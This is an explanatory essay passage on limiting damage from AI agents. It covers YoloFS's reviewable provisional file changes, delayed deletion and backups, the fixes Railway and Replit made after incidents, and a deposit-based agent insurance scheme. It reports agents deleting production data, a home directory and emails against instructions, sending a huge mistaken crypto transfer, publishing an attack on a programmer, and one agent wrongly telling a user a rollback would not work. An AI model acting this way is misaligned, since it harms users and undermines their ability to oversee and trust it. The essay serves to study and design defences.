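A system can let a command run, record what it did and keep the result provisional, instead of predicting what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that works this way. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that handles every request to read or change a file.

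When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original unchanged. The files appear to the agent as if the change had gone through, so it can continue working. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept its own changes.

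Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check the code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and asked the user.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight of 11 tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. But YoloFS held back the changes in every task, so a user could still have rejected them.

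It is less certain whether real users would have done so, because a program played the user in these tests. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing folder is much easier to spot in a list of five changes than in a list of 500. If people get used to accepting these lists, their final review could become less careful, just as single approvals can.

A second test measured the inconvenience on 112 routine single-operation tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, mainly because changes within the project no longer needed approval. Codex also averaged 0.4, but its sandbox allows changes to the project without holding them back for review.

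YoloFS barely slows the computer down. In a trial on the Linux source code, accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds. However, it is a research system that so far runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't have helped the people who lost files on Macs and Windows computers.

YoloFS also can't undo anything that has left the filesystem. Once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, restoring the file doesn't make the password secret again. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads from a protected location, and the answer applies to that location whatever command the agent uses. It can't control what an outside service does with a request, so it couldn't have restored PocketOS's volume, which was on Railway's computers. At best, it would have asked the user before the agent opened the file containing the token.

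An outside service can apply the same idea itself. Railway lets customers collect changes to their infrastructure and review them together before any take effect. An email provider could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them. That might have given Matt Robb time to stop Muse from giving out his address, if he had noticed.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, the service hides deleted data at first and erases it later. This safeguard applies only to deletions, but it doesn't require anyone to review actions in advance.

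The delay before deleted data is permanently erased has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking the system. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return. A longer delay uses more storage and is inconvenient for anyone who wants private data erased quickly.

A delay is a better safeguard against agents than a confirmation step. Crane complained that Railway's API didn't require anyone to type "DELETE" before it erased his volume. That step might make a person hesitate, but an agent that had already decided to delete the volume could probably have supplied the word.

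Delayed deletion doesn't help with overwritten data or emptied tables. For those, the owner needs a separate backup that the agent's credential can't reach.

Home users often mistake a synchronised folder for a backup. If an agent deletes a photograph from a laptop, the sync service may delete it from the phone too. A backup on an external drive is very effective if the drive is unplugged while the agent works, because the agent cannot delete the copies on it.

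### What Railway and Replit changed

Within a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway closed the gap behind it by applying the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API, as announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Railway also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups. Before the change, the API documentation had described volume deletions through the API as permanent, as a Railway employee pointed out in *Postgress volume lost*.

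Two weeks later, Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, the database program many of its customers use. This lets a customer restore a database to an earlier state, so it should also help when an agent has emptied the tables but left the volume intact.

Other safeguards came more slowly. Until August, customers couldn't use the dashboard to cancel the pending deletion of a bucket, which stores files such as images, according to Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026). Abdelwahab had earlier described Railway's philosophy as one in which "every action is undo-able". The same update introduced groups that limit which projects each team member can access, but only for business customers who commit to a minimum level of spending, so a company as small as PocketOS may not qualify.

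Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and limits the agent to a fixed set of tools and the projects the user selects. This would keep a broad, long-lived token off the user's disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent can't "go rogue" through the connection is too strong.

When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, only an instruction protected the live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database, and it reads live data from a copy that it can't change. This rule covers the database that Replit manages, but if the user has connected an outside database and stored the login in the project, the agent may well be able to write to that one.

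The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could destroy data, offers a test on a copy of production and waits for approval. Approval suits this step because publishing is a natural place to stop and the warning describes the effect.

Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, so one deleted by accident on a Friday evening could still be recovered on Monday. Replit's *Data recovery* says customers can also restore a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Core customers who discover corruption eight days after it happened could not restore the database to a point before it.

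Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in July 2025 that the separation applied to all new apps, but some older apps took much longer. Under the previous system, an app and its copies shared a database, including in their published versions. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

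Lemkin's company, SaaStr, also complained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. The lack of access may explain why the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

### Who sets the limits?

Before their incidents, both companies left much of this protection to the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, suggests that this is normal for business software. It documents 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which companies build agents.

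Consumer products were more likely to come with built-in limits. Staufer and colleagues found restricted tools or permissions in eight products and defences against prompt injection in seven, so these limits were far from universal. ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet did not. Business platforms mostly offered optional protections. Seven of the 13 described ways for customers to set their own limits but did not mention sandboxing.

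There is a good argument for letting business customers set their own limits on agents. The platform provider can't tell which of a customer's databases is live, or whether deleting 10,000 records is a disaster or the monthly cleanup. A fixed ban would block useful work, and the customer would look for a way to turn it off. Large companies also have administrators who can write suitable rules.

A private user has no administrator, so limits that depend on the user will often not exist. The provider also sees problems across all its users and can correct a bad setting for everyone at once. But users have to accept the provider's judgement about what needs protection, and Muse's settings protected Robb's money better than his address.

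The usual division between business and consumer customers may not suit small companies. PocketOS was a business customer, but like a private user, it had nobody whose job was to examine tokens. The best arrangement for infrastructure is probably to give every customer a safe default, such as delayed deletion, and offer stricter rules to those who want them. Railway and Replit both moved in this direction. Anthropic still treats the groups differently. Auto mode is the default on its individual and team plans, but enterprise customers have to turn it on.

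Customers who set their own limits also need to know how the agent behaves, and few providers tell them. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. Business platforms tend to publish security certifications instead. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but gave no results. Such a test wouldn't necessarily show how often the agent changes the wrong record.

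The index relies on public information, so a product with no published results may still have been tested thoroughly. But unpublished tests don't help a customer decide how much access to give the product.

### Paying for what gets through

Hua and colleagues assume that some harm will get past every safeguard. In their deposit scheme, verifiable agent insurance, the provider backs its promises with money locked on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The provider also sets the payout for a broken promise in advance.

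While the agent works, the harness logs its tool calls and regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of the log, so later changes are detectable. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise posts a small bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins. Recording a session this way costs less than a cent.

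Hua and colleagues then used published accounts of nine real incidents, without rerunning them, to consider how the scheme would have handled each one. In eight, they found a promise that could have covered at least part of what happened, though usually only if the harness had recorded the right facts.

Automated limits are best suited to payments. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 when the stranger had asked for about $320. A program could detect that the transfer exceeded a spending cap without knowing why the agent made it.

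Deletions are harder for the scheme to prevent. Replit's agent would have broken a promise never to use a destructive database tool without permission. The scheme could have covered the deletion of Summer Yue's emails only if the harness had recorded her instruction to wait and the agent had used a dedicated email tool. When an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory with a typed command, the verifier could have checked whether the user had approved that exact command, but, like a command filter, it could not have checked which files the command would delete.

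In the ninth case, an agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. This case didn't fit at all, because no simple rule can determine whether an article is unfair.

Although it is called insurance, the scheme works more like a security deposit, because each provider puts up its own money instead of pooling risk with others. This gives the provider a reason to prevent damage, but it doesn't reduce any damage that occurs. The provider also sets the payout in advance, so it may differ greatly from the loss.

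That is acceptable for a consumer who wants $60 back for the wrong printer ink. For infrastructure, a provider would have to lock up $100 million to guarantee $500,000 to each of 200 companies. It could deposit much less if failures were independent, but one bad update could hit many customers at once and empty the smaller fund. The remaining claimants would then have to wait until someone added more money.
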